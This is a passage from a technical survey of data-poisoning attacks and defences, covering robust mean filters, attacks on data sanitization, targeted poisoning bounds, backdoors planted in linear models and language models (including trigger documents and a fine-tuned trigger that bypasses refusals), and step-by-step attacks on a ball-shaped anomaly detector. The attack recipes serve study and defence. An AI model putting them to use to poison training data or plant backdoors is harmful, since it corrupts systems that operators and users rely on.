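In the example, step 2 finds the diagonal, with a variance of 9.9. Along this line, the mean is at 1.0 and the poison is at 10. Keeping only the points within 5 of the mean, between −4 and 6, removes all of the poison and about 3 in 100,000 honest points. On the next pass the largest variance is back near 1, and the filter returns a mean close to zero.

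Real attackers would not put all their poison in one spot, where the duplicates would be obvious. Suppose the poisoned points vary as honest points do, but around a position 3 from the centre on the diagonal. They are then about 10.4 from the centre, well within the honest range, and no two coincide. They move the mean by 0.30 and raise the variance along the diagonal to 1.81. Removing every point more than 3 from the mean along the diagonal catches only 38% of them, which out of 10,000 training points is about 380 poisoned points, and also removes about 36 honest ones. The error of the mean falls to 0.16 and the variance to 1.27, and the next pass needs a closer cut-off.

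The filter inevitably removes some honest points, so the proof has to show that it removes more poisoned ones. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that when the variance in some direction is well above 1, a cut-off exists for which less than a third of the removed points are honest. The proof relies on a property they call stability, which means that in a large enough honest sample, every subset containing at least a share 1 − ε of the points has a mean close to the true one and a variance close to 1 in every direction. The excess variance must therefore come from the poisoned points. Because there are few of them, they must on average lie far out to produce it, so a cut-off can catch them.

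A randomised version removes each point with a probability that depends on its squared distance from the mean along the suspect direction. It works even if the operator knows only that the honest data's variance is at most 1 in every direction. Diakonikolas and Kane report that it usually finished in a few passes on real datasets with added poison.

### Why the remaining poison does little harm

The filter misses some of the poison, but it doesn't need to find all of it. Poisoned points at distance 10 in random directions may be impossible to tell from clean ones, but their effects on the mean cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane compare harmful poison to a conspiracy, because many points must shift the mean in roughly the same direction to move it.

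The variance limits how hard they can push. To move the mean by s, a share ε of the points must lie on average s/ε from the honest centre in that direction. With a 10% share, moving the mean by 1 requires an average distance of 10. The distance enters the variance squared, so the total variance in that direction is at least

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)s²/ε,

or 0.9 + 9s² for a 10% share.

| Shift of the mean | Average position of the poison along the direction | Smallest possible variance in that direction |
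|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 9.90 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.15 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1.71 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |

If the variance cannot exceed 1, the largest possible shift is ε/√(1 − ε), which is 0.105 when the poisoned share ε is 10%. This limit does not depend on the number of dimensions, whereas pointwise mimicry allowed a shift of 1.0 in 100 dimensions and 10 in 10,000.

The attacker can reach 0.105 by placing every poisoned point at exactly 1.05 along the diagonal and letting the points vary like honest ones in all other directions. The covariance matrix is then the same as for honest data, so this is moment mimicry, but a histogram of positions along the diagonal would expose it by showing a tenth of the data at a single value. It is hard to know which direction to check, because there are infinitely many and the variance is 1 in all of them.

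With complete mimicry, even the right histogram does not help locate the honest centre. If the attacker arranges the poison along the diagonal, as in the argument with two candidates, the mean moves by 0.14 and the variance along the diagonal rises to 1.12. An operator who knew the honest variance exactly could conclude that the data contained poison, but still couldn't tell on which side of the shifted mean the honest centre lay, because the data would be symmetric about that mean.

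The filter must allow some excess variance because, with 10,000 honest points in 100 dimensions, chance alone raises the largest variance in any direction to about 1.2. Poison can go undetected within that margin. The stability property also requires a sample size on the order of d/ε², which is 10,000 points here, ignoring constant factors.

An attacker who can also delete honest points can move the mean further without raising the variance. Suppose the attacker replaces the tenth of the honest points lowest on the diagonal with poison at 2.2 along it. The variance along the diagonal stays at 1, because the deletion lowers it as much as the poison raises it, but the mean moves by 0.39. Because of such attacks, the filter's error guarantee for normal data is of order ε√log(1/ε), slightly worse than the best possible order ε. Diakonikolas and Kane report that a more elaborate filter reaches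 order ε against attackers who can only add points. If attackers can also delete points, a known result shows that no algorithm in a broad class can achieve this improvement in reasonable time.

The most restrictive condition is that the operator must know how much honest data vary. On a network, the diagonal is the direction in which all links are busy at once, and honest traffic may well vary more in that direction than in any other. If its variance there is 30, an extra 9 is easy to miss. Diakonikolas and colleagues give a method for normal data with unknown variances and correlations. It compares fourth powers of the data with what a normal distribution would produce. The method needs on the order of d²/ε² points, or a million in the example, and it relies on the honest data being normally distributed.

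### Five filters against 3% poison

The filters in common use when the spectral filter appeared were simpler, and most scored each training point separately. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five of them on linear classifiers rather than anomaly detectors. The classifiers learned to sort Enron emails into spam and legitimate mail, or IMDB film reviews into positive and negative. Each filter removed suspicious examples before training.

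The attacker could add three examples for every 100 clean ones, and chose both their text and their labels. For Enron, with 4,137 clean emails, this came to about 124 poisoned emails. The filter was fitted to the clean and poisoned data together and then removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, so it discarded more examples than the attacker had added.

| What the filter removes | How the poison gets past it |
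|---|---|
| Points far from the centre of their class | It stays just within the permitted distance |
| Points far from their class centre along the line joining the two centres | It stays within the limit on this line too |
| Points that a classifier trained on all the data fits badly | It sits in tight clusters, which the classifier has a strong incentive to fit |
| Points outside the main directions of variation | A cluster can become one of the main directions |
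| Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Its nearest neighbours are other poisoned points |

The classifier's error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. Koh and colleagues measured each attack by the damage it did against the most effective of the five filters, so none of the five would have prevented these increases.

The most successful attacks started with a decoy, a bad classifier that still fitted the clean data fairly well. They then used poison chosen to move training towards the decoy while staying within every filter's limits. Because the decoy fitted the poison well, the poison no longer looked badly fitted once training had moved towards the decoy. One of these attacks reached 17% error on Enron in 27 seconds, while a direct search without a decoy took 286 minutes.

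Clustering the poison did not limit what the attacker could achieve. Koh and colleagues prove that, for this kind of classifier and fixed filter limits, copies of just two distinct points, one in each class, can achieve whatever any set of poisoned points can. The attacker can get past a filter that deletes duplicates by adding a little noise to each copy. When Koh and colleagues ran the direct search without clustering, two of the filters caught much of the poison and kept the error on Enron at or below 11%.

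The spectral filter is designed to detect clusters. The filter for the main directions of variation also uses eigenvectors, but it keeps points that lie along the directions of greatest variance and removes points that lie far from them. A tight cluster that creates a new direction of high variance can therefore pass this filter, whereas a spectral filter would examine that direction first.

The large number of features probably helped the attacker too. The Enron data have 5,116, mostly counts of single words. If the features were independent standard normal variables, 3% poison at a typical distance from the mean would move the mean by about two standard deviations. This is only a rough guide because word counts are not normally distributed. But Koh and colleagues also connect their results to the fact that the error of traditional estimators grows with the square root of the number of features.

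The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test examples and the training procedure. Without the test examples, the strongest attack on Enron reached 19% instead of 24%. When the defender trained with a different loss function, the filter for badly fitted points prevented much of the damage. The attacks also did much less damage on two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish. The results come from small linear models and are several years old. They show that filters that score points one at a time can fail badly, but the size of the effect depends on the data.

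### Filters that learn from the poisoned data

A filter needs a definition of normal data before it can remove anything. An attacker has to work within fixed limits if that definition comes from clean data, but can also move the limits if it comes from the poisoned data. For example, 10% poison raised the one-dimensional detector's limit from 3.00 to 3.57.

How much this matters depends on the filter. A filter that removes points farther than r from the true mean keeps any surviving poison within r of that mean. If the filter uses the poisoned mean instead, which has moved towards the poison, the limit rises to r/(1 − ε), where ε is the poison's share of the data. That is 11% farther for a 10% share and 30% farther for a 23% share, so a filter based on distance alone is fairly hard to corrupt.

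The filter that uses the line between two class centres is much easier to corrupt. Suppose the centres are 2 apart in the 100-dimensional example, and the attacker adds poison to one class at a distance of 10 from its centre, at right angles to the line. If poison makes up 3% of that class, its centre moves by 0.3 and the line turns by about 9 degrees. At 23%, the centre moves by 2.3 and the line turns by 49 degrees. The filter then measures distances along a direction that the attacker has largely chosen.

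To examine this difference, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang combined the two filters based on class centres and calculated an upper limit on the damage any attack could do to a given dataset (*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2017). When the filters used the true centres, the limit was low enough to guarantee protection for the two image datasets, but not for Enron or IMDB. They then computed the centres from the poisoned data instead. Koh and colleagues report that an attack designed to move those centres, with 30 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, raised the error on handwritten 1s and 7s by 39 percentage points.

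Koh and colleagues measured the same effect with two versions of one of their own attacks. The first treated the filter's limits as fixed at their clean values. The second repeatedly worked out how the poison would change the limits and adjusted the poison to match. On the handwritten digits, again with 30 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, the error rose by 1.1 percentage points in the first version and 7.5 in the second. On Enron with 3% poison, adjusting for the changing limits added only a few percentage points, which fits the small rotation of the line at that share. Most of the damage at 3% came from poison that would also have passed a filter with clean limits.

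### Stealthy poison in regression

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested stronger defences against attackers who control much more of the data. They studied models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. They argue that large shares of poison are realistic when the data come from sensors, because many devices share the same weakness and an attacker who can compromise one can compromise others with little extra effort. An attacker who controls many points can make each one less harmful and harder to notice.

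Their attack maximises a weighted difference,

α × (error of the poisoned model) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection),

after rescaling both terms so that neither dominates. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 mostly about stealth. The risk of detection depends on two copies of the regression line fitted to clean data, one shifted up and the other down by the standard deviation of the honest errors. It is lowest when the poison lies on one of these lines. Each poisoned point is then about as far from the clean prediction as a typical honest point, but all of them can be on the same side. Poison at 1 moved the one-dimensional median in the same way.

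The attacker knew the training data but not which defence was in use. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues ran the attack on four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, with poison making up 0% to 45% of the training data. They first tested three defences. TRIM repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest errors. Huber regression limits the influence of large errors. SEVER applies the spectral idea to each point's pull on the model and removes those with an unusually strong pull.

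Without a defence, stealthier attacks did less damage. But with α at 0.1, most defences produced a larger error than using no defence. Even against the least stealthy attack, some defences helped only while the poison stayed below about 15%. The same pattern appeared in small neural networks, where the defences did worse overall.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that these defences have a tipping point. TRIM relies on poisoned points having larger errors than clean ones. As the share of poison grows, the fitted model moves towards the poisoned points, until the clean points have the larger errors and TRIM removes them instead. In a simulated example, this began at about 24% poison, even though TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points.

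Some of the defences' poor performance at low poisoning rates comes from the experiment's setup rather than the attack's stealth. Defences that need a target number of points to remove were set to reject 40% of the data, however much of it was poisoned. With 10% poison, such a defence discards at least 30 honest points for every 100 in the dataset, even if it finds all the poison. This setting can't explain all of the poor performance, because Huber regression doesn't use a removal target and still did badly on three of the four datasets.

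The variance formula suggests another reason why stealth is worthwhile for an attacker who controls a large share of the data. Poison that leaves every variance at 1 can move a mean by ε/√(1 − ε), which is 0.03 for a 3% share and 0.52 for a 40% share. An attacker with 40% of the data can therefore do serious harm without creating excess variance for a spectral filter to find. The guarantees for such filters apply to small shares and require the operator to know how honest data behave. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say real settings usually violate the assumptions behind provable defences of this kind.

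They also propose a defence, BayesClean, which estimates how uncertain the model is about each prediction and removes points too far from the prediction relative to that uncertainty. Poison that disagrees with the honest data increases the estimated uncertainty, which widens the range of accepted values. BayesClean needs no estimate of the share of poison, and it beat most of the other defences once that share exceeded 20% to 30%. But in the experiments it accepted only points within about half a standard deviation of the prediction. If errors are normal, that cutoff also removes about six in ten honest points.

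## Why a small overall error does not protect a chosen target

Intruders who poison a detector usually want it to accept one chosen intrusion, and they leave the rest of its behaviour alone. Researchers call this targeted poisoning. Robust estimators limit the error of a parameter, such as the centre of the data. Other defences limit an average, such as the share of all inputs that a model misjudges. Neither limit automatically applies to the one input that the intruder chose.

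### The margin between the target and the alarm limit

For the one-dimensional detector, a bound on the parameters also limits which decisions an attacker can change. An attacker who controls 10% of the data can raise the upper limit by 0.57, from 3.00 to 3.57. An intrusion that registers as 3.3 is 0.3 beyond the clean limit, so the attacker can get it through. An intrusion at 10 is 7 beyond the clean limit, and the detector flags it whatever the attacker does with that 10%. An attack succeeds if the target's margin, its distance beyond the clean limit, is less than the shift the attacker can cause.

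The equations behind the figure of 3.57 also give the share of poison that an attacker needs for each target.

| Target | Distance beyond the limit of 3 | Share of poison needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.3 | about 6% |
| 5 | 2 | about 24% |
| 10 | 7 | about 41% |

The detector's average error does not reveal the attack. At 10% poisoning, the poisoned and clean detectors disagree on only about one honest value in 500, and the poisoning makes false alarms rarer.

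The margin argument works because this detector has only two adjustable numbers. To get a value of 10 accepted, the attacker has to move the limit past everything between 3 and 10, which takes a lot of poison. A more flexible model might accept the 10 and still flag the values between 3 and 10.

### What the attacker gains by knowing the target

Suppose a model learns a yes-or-no answer for each of 50 equally common kinds of input by taking a majority vote among the training examples of that kind. The honest labels are always right, and the attacker can replace slightly more than 1% of the training set. Each kind makes up 2% of the data, so the attacker can outvote the honest examples of one kind. This raises the model's average error to only 2%. But an attacker who knows which input the model will face can target that kind, and the model will answer wrongly every time.

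*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. Suppose some model in the class fits the honest data perfectly and the attacker can replace a share η of the examples. The best achievable error on a target known to the attacker is then of order dη, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. The error therefore grows with both the flexibility of the model and the share of poison. In the example, d is 50, so with η at 1%, dη is one half, which offers little protection.

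Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that when labels are noisy, the unavoidable extra error rises to order √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 1 and 1% poison, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

Noise helps the attacker because it can leave the data almost evenly split, so that changing a few examples reverses the prediction. Take 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and a learner that predicts whichever side came up more often. The number of heads has a standard deviation of only 50, so an attacker who knows the next toss and can replace 100 past tosses can make the learner wrong about 98% of the time. A random guess would be wrong only half the time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every learner without a random element has a weakness of this kind. Chornomaz and colleagues propose choosing among the possible models at random, giving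 more weight to those that fit the data better, so that changing a few examples changes the probabilities only a little. They also show that a suitably designed learner keeps its guarantee even if the attacker can see its random numbers.

### Poison needed against three anomaly detectors

In a Purdue University doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava (2019) estimated how many poisoned points an attacker needs to get a given anomaly past three common detectors, all of which can learn normal regions of irregular shape. The experiments used samples of 700 normal points from data on network intrusions, credit card fraud, thyroid disease and the performance of Yahoo services.

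| Detector | How it works | How the poison works | Average poison needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | Grows clusters from points with enough close neighbours and flags points outside every cluster | Links the target to a cluster through a chain of dense spots | 6% |
| Local outlier factor | Compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours | Fills in the space around the target | 1.4% |
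| One-class support vector machine | Draws a smooth boundary around most of the data | Makes the boundary expand to include the target | 0.76% |

For DBSCAN, the thesis derives a simple upper estimate. Let r be the radius within which the detector counts neighbours, m the number of neighbours it requires, and D the distance from the target to the nearest cluster. An attacker who knows only the general distribution of the data needs about

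m × ⌈D/(2r)⌉

points, where the brackets mean rounding up. With m at 30, r at 0.4 and D at 1, that is 60 points. An attacker who can see the data needs fewer, because stray honest points may already form part of the chain.

The formula does not include the size of the training set. Sixty points are 8.6% of a set of 700 and 0.06% of a set of 100,000, but they build the same chain in both. The contamination share therefore means little here unless the operator raises m as the data grow. (The experiments used an m of 30, about 4% of the data.) The formula also omits the number of measurements, because the chain runs in a straight line however many dimensions there are.

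The one-class support vector machine behaves differently. A setting called ν caps the share of training points that can fall outside the boundary. The simpler of two attacks in the thesis adds points farther out than the target, using up this allowance so that the boundary expands to include the target. The estimated number of points needed is ν times the size of the training set, minus the number of legitimate points already farther out than the target. This number grows with the data, so the contamination share is a sensible measure for this attack. But ν was only 1% or 2% in the experiments with the most successful version of the detector, so an attacker would need to add at most 7 to 14 points. A more elaborate attack needed about four on average, and a target just outside the boundary might need only one.

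The attacks mostly reduced false alarms, as in the one-dimensional example. For one type of network attack, DBSCAN's false alarm rate fell from 1.7% to 0.3%. A standard precaution is to train ten support vector machines on random samples of the data and average their votes. This typically caught the target in only one case in ten, because most of the poison remained in every sample. Bhargava left out more of the points near the boundary and caught the target in 60% to 90% of cases, but with more false alarms. Combining different detectors may also help, because poison made for DBSCAN rarely fooled the support vector machine, though it usually fooled the local outlier factor.

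These experiments were small, and the attacker knew which detector was in use. They still show how little poison an attacker can need for a single target when the detector's model of normal data is flexible.

### Models with room for an exception

A model can learn an exception if it has capacity that the honest data do not use. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) formalises this for backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger, such as a phrase or a small patch in an image, that the attacker later adds to an input. Targeted poisoning in the strict sense leaves the chosen input unchanged, but both attacks depend on the model treating a few inputs differently from the rest. The paper defines memorization capacity as the number of sets of inputs, irrelevant to the honest data, that a class of models can memorise while still classifying the honest data correctly. If this number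 is zero, no backdoor attack of the kind the paper studies can succeed, and if it is at least k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

Even a linear model can have such spare capacity. It multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. If a feature is 0 in all the honest data, its weight affects no honest prediction, so the attacker can set it freely. One training example with a large value in that feature and a label of the attacker's choice can be enough. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) finds that one example suffices for linear models and for a common type of neural network. In experiments where one feature was 0 in every honest example, the clean and poisoned linear models gave identical outputs on honest data, so average error could not reveal the attack. Where the honest data used the feature, accuracy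 sometimes dropped modestly.

One poisoned point in a million barely changes the median because the other points count equally towards it. In a flexible model, the honest points may not affect the part of the model that the poison changes. The relevant comparison is therefore between the poison and the honest data that affect the target, but the contamination share compares the poison with all the honest data.

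### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Language models are an extreme case, since developers train them on billions of words from the public web. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiments on such poisoning up to that time, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter. The researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and on double that amount. They ran each set-up three times with each of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

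The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers tested for the backdoor by measuring perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 after the trigger indicated a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, increasing perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model learned the backdoor at about the same stage of training as the smallest, although it saw more than 20 times as much clean text. The models still wrote coherent text without the trigger.

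The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in other tests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. The same pattern held when they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German.

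The researchers did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and more complex behaviours may need more poisoned documents. The poisoned documents in the main experiment were also easy to recognise because they contained hundreds of random tokens. The study therefore shows how few documents can be enough, but not how many would get past a filter. The attacks on outlier filters described earlier suggest that a filter which scores each document separately may do little to stop them.

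### Average damage during pre-training

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how poison affects a language model's average performance. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training data contained poison, and compared their perplexity on clean text. They did not measure whether any targeted attack succeeded, and they used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do.

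Their first theorem explains why an average can be so insensitive to poison. If the training objective depends smoothly on the poison share ε, the model's parameters move in proportion to ε, but its average loss on clean data generally rises in proportion to ε². The clean model sits at the lowest point of the loss curve, which is flat there, so a small step away barely raises the loss.

Ten per cent poison moves the median by 0.14, which raises the average squared distance of honest values from the estimated centre by only 2% (0.14² is 0.02), but the alarm limit moves by the full 0.14 even if the spread stays the same. A model's response to one chosen input shifts in proportion to ε because it is generally not at a minimum. As ε shrinks, the damage to the average becomes negligible well before the damage to the target does.

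In the actual training runs, the damage grew as a fractional power of ε, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. To explain this, Halder and colleagues analysed a regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry useful information. The model limits the influence of such examples. A tighter limit keeps out more poison but also discards more honest information, and the best compromise produces fractional exponents. Suppose the chance that an example's size exceeds t falls as 1/t³. Cutting the poison share to a tenth then reduces the damage about 4-fold if the number of parameters grows in step with the data, and about 22-fold if data are plentiful. Halder and colleagues offer the link from this model to language models as a hypothesis.

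### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Adding honest data reduces the attacker's share, which always lowers the median's maximum bias. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that it can have the opposite effect in language models. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained any German, and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and always answered other users in English.

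More training does not explain the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, again without clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

The proposed explanation is that the poisoned lists leave two possible causes for the German influence, the number task and the name Michael. Training on them alone attributes it mostly to the task, so it doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists involve the same task without the influence, which leaves the name as the likely cause. Clarke and colleagues express this in a regression model that gives the strength of the backdoor as

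L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)),

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the influence to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values they use, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the strength for 5,000 poisoned lists is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean lists. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), it stays at 0.03. In the experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions indeed removed the effect.

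The effect also appeared in an image classifier and with more harmful behaviour. Examples of cheating on tasks, paired with an instruction that encouraged cheating, barely changed the model on their own. When mixed with clean examples, they raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, but did not raise the rate under a normal instruction.

The attack still needed a minimum amount of poison, about 500 lists among 100,000 clean ones for Qwen3-8B. When the poisoned share was very low, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again. The experiments covered only fine-tuning of two small language models and a small image classifier, so they don't show that dilution generally helps attackers. But they undermine the natural check of training a model on suspect data alone to see whether it misbehaves.

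### The lethal dose conjecture

A measure that accounted for how much the honest data reveal about the target would be more useful than the contamination share. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, by Wang, Levine and Feizi, proposes one. Suppose the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to judge a particular input correctly. Under their conjecture, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. If n is 1,000, a training set of a million can tolerate at most on the order of 1,000 poisoned examples.

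The intuition is that if N/n of the total examples are poisoned, a random sample of n will contain about one poisoned example, so the learner can no longer rely on getting n clean ones. The conjecture assumes that the attacker can add and remove examples and knows the honest distribution.

Wang and colleagues proved it for several simple problems. In one, a learner has to memorise unrelated labels for m equally common inputs. It needs about m examples to see a given input at all, so with a training set of N examples it can tolerate about N/m poisoned ones, which is also the average number of honest examples of that input. If an input appears once in 100,000 examples, a training set of a million contains about ten honest copies of it, and a similar number of poisoned copies, about 0.001% of the data, can outweigh them.

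Another proof covers classes that each follow a normal distribution. An input almost midway between the two nearest class centres takes many clean examples to classify and tolerates little poison, while an input much closer to one centre tolerates more. The target's margin therefore matters here, as it did for the alarm limit. The required n differs so much between inputs that an average would hide the most vulnerable ones, so Wang and colleagues state the conjecture separately for each input.

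The experiments with 250 documents are consistent with the conjecture, even though N/n grows with the size of the training set. N/n is an upper limit on what the best defence can tolerate, and ordinary training may tolerate far less. Honest text also contains few or no examples of how to respond to an attacker's secret trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poison.

### Votes over separate parts of the data

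Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that Levine and Feizi had introduced earlier, can guarantee single predictions. It works as follows.

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k subsets, based only on the example's own content.
2. The operator trains a separate model on each subset.
3. For a new input, each model votes and the majority decides.

Adding or removing one example affects only one subset, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 200 of 250 models vote to flag an input and 50 vote to accept it. Each changed vote reduces the lead of 150 by two, so after 74 changes the result is still 126 to 124. The operator can therefore certify that no 74 additions or removals could have reversed this decision. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. The guarantee also means that if an attacker has already added no more than 74 points to the training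 set, the decision is the same as it would have been without them.

If the lethal dose conjecture is true, this method is close to the best possible. If each model needs n examples, an operator can form N/n subsets, and the vote can withstand on the order of N/n changes. Models that learn from fewer examples therefore allow more subsets and stronger certificates. Wang and colleagues reduced the number of examples each model needed by training on altered copies of the images in each subset. This roughly doubled the certified amount of poison on a standard set of small photographs and more than tripled it on a set of road signs, with similar accuracy.

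Such a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, as Hanneke and colleagues note of their own certificate. If most of the models would accept an intrusion even after training on clean data, the vote certifies the wrong answer. Most of the models may also flag rare legitimate behaviour, because a pattern that occurs 20 times in the training data can appear in at most 20 of the 250 subsets.

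The certificate depends only on the number of poisoned points, not their values. Its proof assumes that a single poisoned point gives the attacker complete control over the model trained on the subset containing it. The guarantee is therefore the same whether the poison is at 1 or at 1,000, and it does not depend on an outlier filter finding either. This suits flexible models, for which one ordinary-looking point may be enough to give the attacker that control.

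For a simple robust detector, the same assumption is far too pessimistic. Suppose an operator splits 10,000 points into 100 subsets and computes alarm limits from the median and MAD of each. All 100 detectors flag a value of 10, so the certificate covers 49 added points, or about 0.5% of the data. The margin argument for a single detector trained on all the data shows that the same decision holds against nearly 41% poison, because it accounts for how little one bad value can move a median.

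## Moving a detector's centre step by step

Every bound so far covers one round of training. For one simple detector, researchers have worked out exactly how far the centre moves in total when an attacker poisons round after round. This detector, from Nelson's iterated game, is a ball of fixed radius around the mean of the training data.

In self-filtered retraining, the detector retrains only on points that its current version accepted as normal. It flags and discards any new point outside the ball and adds every other point to the training data, which moves the mean slightly. In one dimension, a ball of radius 3 around a mean of 0 has limits of −3 and 3, so an extreme value such as 1,000 never reaches the training data.

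*Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to work on detectors for viruses and intrusions. Nelson had helped build a detector for email viruses, and recalls that the team never considered that its training data might contain malicious points. He then analysed the ball-shaped detector in a 2005 master's thesis and a 2006 paper with Anthony Joseph. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) extended the analysis to detectors that forget old data and to attackers who control only part of the traffic. A longer version, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012), also covers a limit on false alarms.

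All of these analyses keep the radius fixed, so the attacker can move the ball but not enlarge it. Operators usually set the radius by hand after looking at the alarms, and Kloft and Laskov point out that a radius learned from the data could be poisoned too. The analyses also assume that the attacker can add points but not change or delete them, and always knows where the centre is. The last assumption is more realistic than it may seem, because anyone who can watch the traffic to a server sees roughly the data that its detector learns from.

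### The best place for a poisoned point

Suppose the detector has n training points with mean c and accepts a new point x. The new mean is

c + (x − c)/(n + 1).

The shift therefore depends only on the distance and direction from the current centre to x. The detector accepts x only if this distance is no more than the radius, so the best poisoned point is the one on the edge of the ball nearest the target. A point farther out in the same direction would move the centre more, but the detector would discard it. Any other accepted point would move the centre less far towards the target.

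With 1,000 training points and limits of −3 and 3, the attacker places the first poisoned point at 3, which moves the centre to about 0.003. The upper limit is now 3.003, so the next poisoned point can go there. Each poisoned point sits one radius from the current centre, however far the centre has already moved. Taking the largest possible step now does not shorten any later step, so the attacker gains nothing by planning ahead.

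Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the displacement D, the distance the centre has moved towards the target divided by the radius. The detector accepts a target that started D radii outside the ball once the centre has moved D radii towards it. If the radius is 3, an intrusion at a distance of 5 from the original centre starts 2 outside the ball, so the centre must move two thirds of a radius.

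### If the detector keeps all its data

A detector that never deletes anything becomes harder to move as it learns. The first poisoned point is one of n + 1 training points, the second is one of n + 2, and so on. After i poisoned points the displacement is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Solving for i gives the attacker's minimum effort,

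i ≥ n(eᴰ − 1).

The effort grows exponentially with the distance to the target, as Nelson and Joseph reported in 2006. The table compares this with the effort against a detector that keeps only 1,000 points at a time, where the effort is n × D.

| Displacement, in radii | Poisoned points needed if the detector keeps all data (1,000 at the start) | Poisoned points needed with a fixed window of 1,000 |
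|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 198 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,414 | 5,000 |

Keeping all the data means an attacker needs many more poison points to reach a distant target, but hardly any more to reach one just outside the ball. No target becomes unreachable, because the distance the centre can move grows with the logarithm of the number of poison points, which has no upper limit.

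These figures assume that the detector updates after every point. Nelson also solved the case in which it retrains only T times during the attack. The minimum effort is then

i ≥ n[(1 − D/T)⁻ᵀ − 1].

With 1,000 initial points and a target three radii away, an attacker needs about 20,980 points over 52 retrainings, 34,400 over ten and 255,000 over four. With three retrainings the attack is impossible, because points on the edge of the ball can never move the mean by a whole radius in one retraining. The best attack adds larger batches each time, since each batch has to move a mean that includes all the earlier points. Over four retrainings, the batches are 3,000, 12,000, 48,000 and 192,000 points.

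### Long memory and adaptation

Old data slows a detector's response to legitimate changes as well as to poison. Suppose normal traffic changes by a modest amount and stays at the new level. A detector that keeps all its data and starts with n points will have moved only i/(n + i) of the way to the new level after i new points. If it has three years of data, it will need another three years to get halfway. A detector that keeps only the latest n points adapts completely after n new ones.

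Nelson regards this as a serious weakness of the exponential bound, as do Kloft and Laskov, who suggest a large window as a compromise. With a window of 10,000 points, an attacker needs 30,000 points instead of 3,000 to move the centre three radii, but the detector also takes ten times as many points to adapt to a legitimate change in the data.

Self-filtering makes adaptation even harder. If normal traffic changes so much that most of it falls outside the ball, the detector discards the new honest points and does not adapt, regardless of its memory. An attacker avoids this filtering by moving the ball in small steps.

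### Which old point to remove

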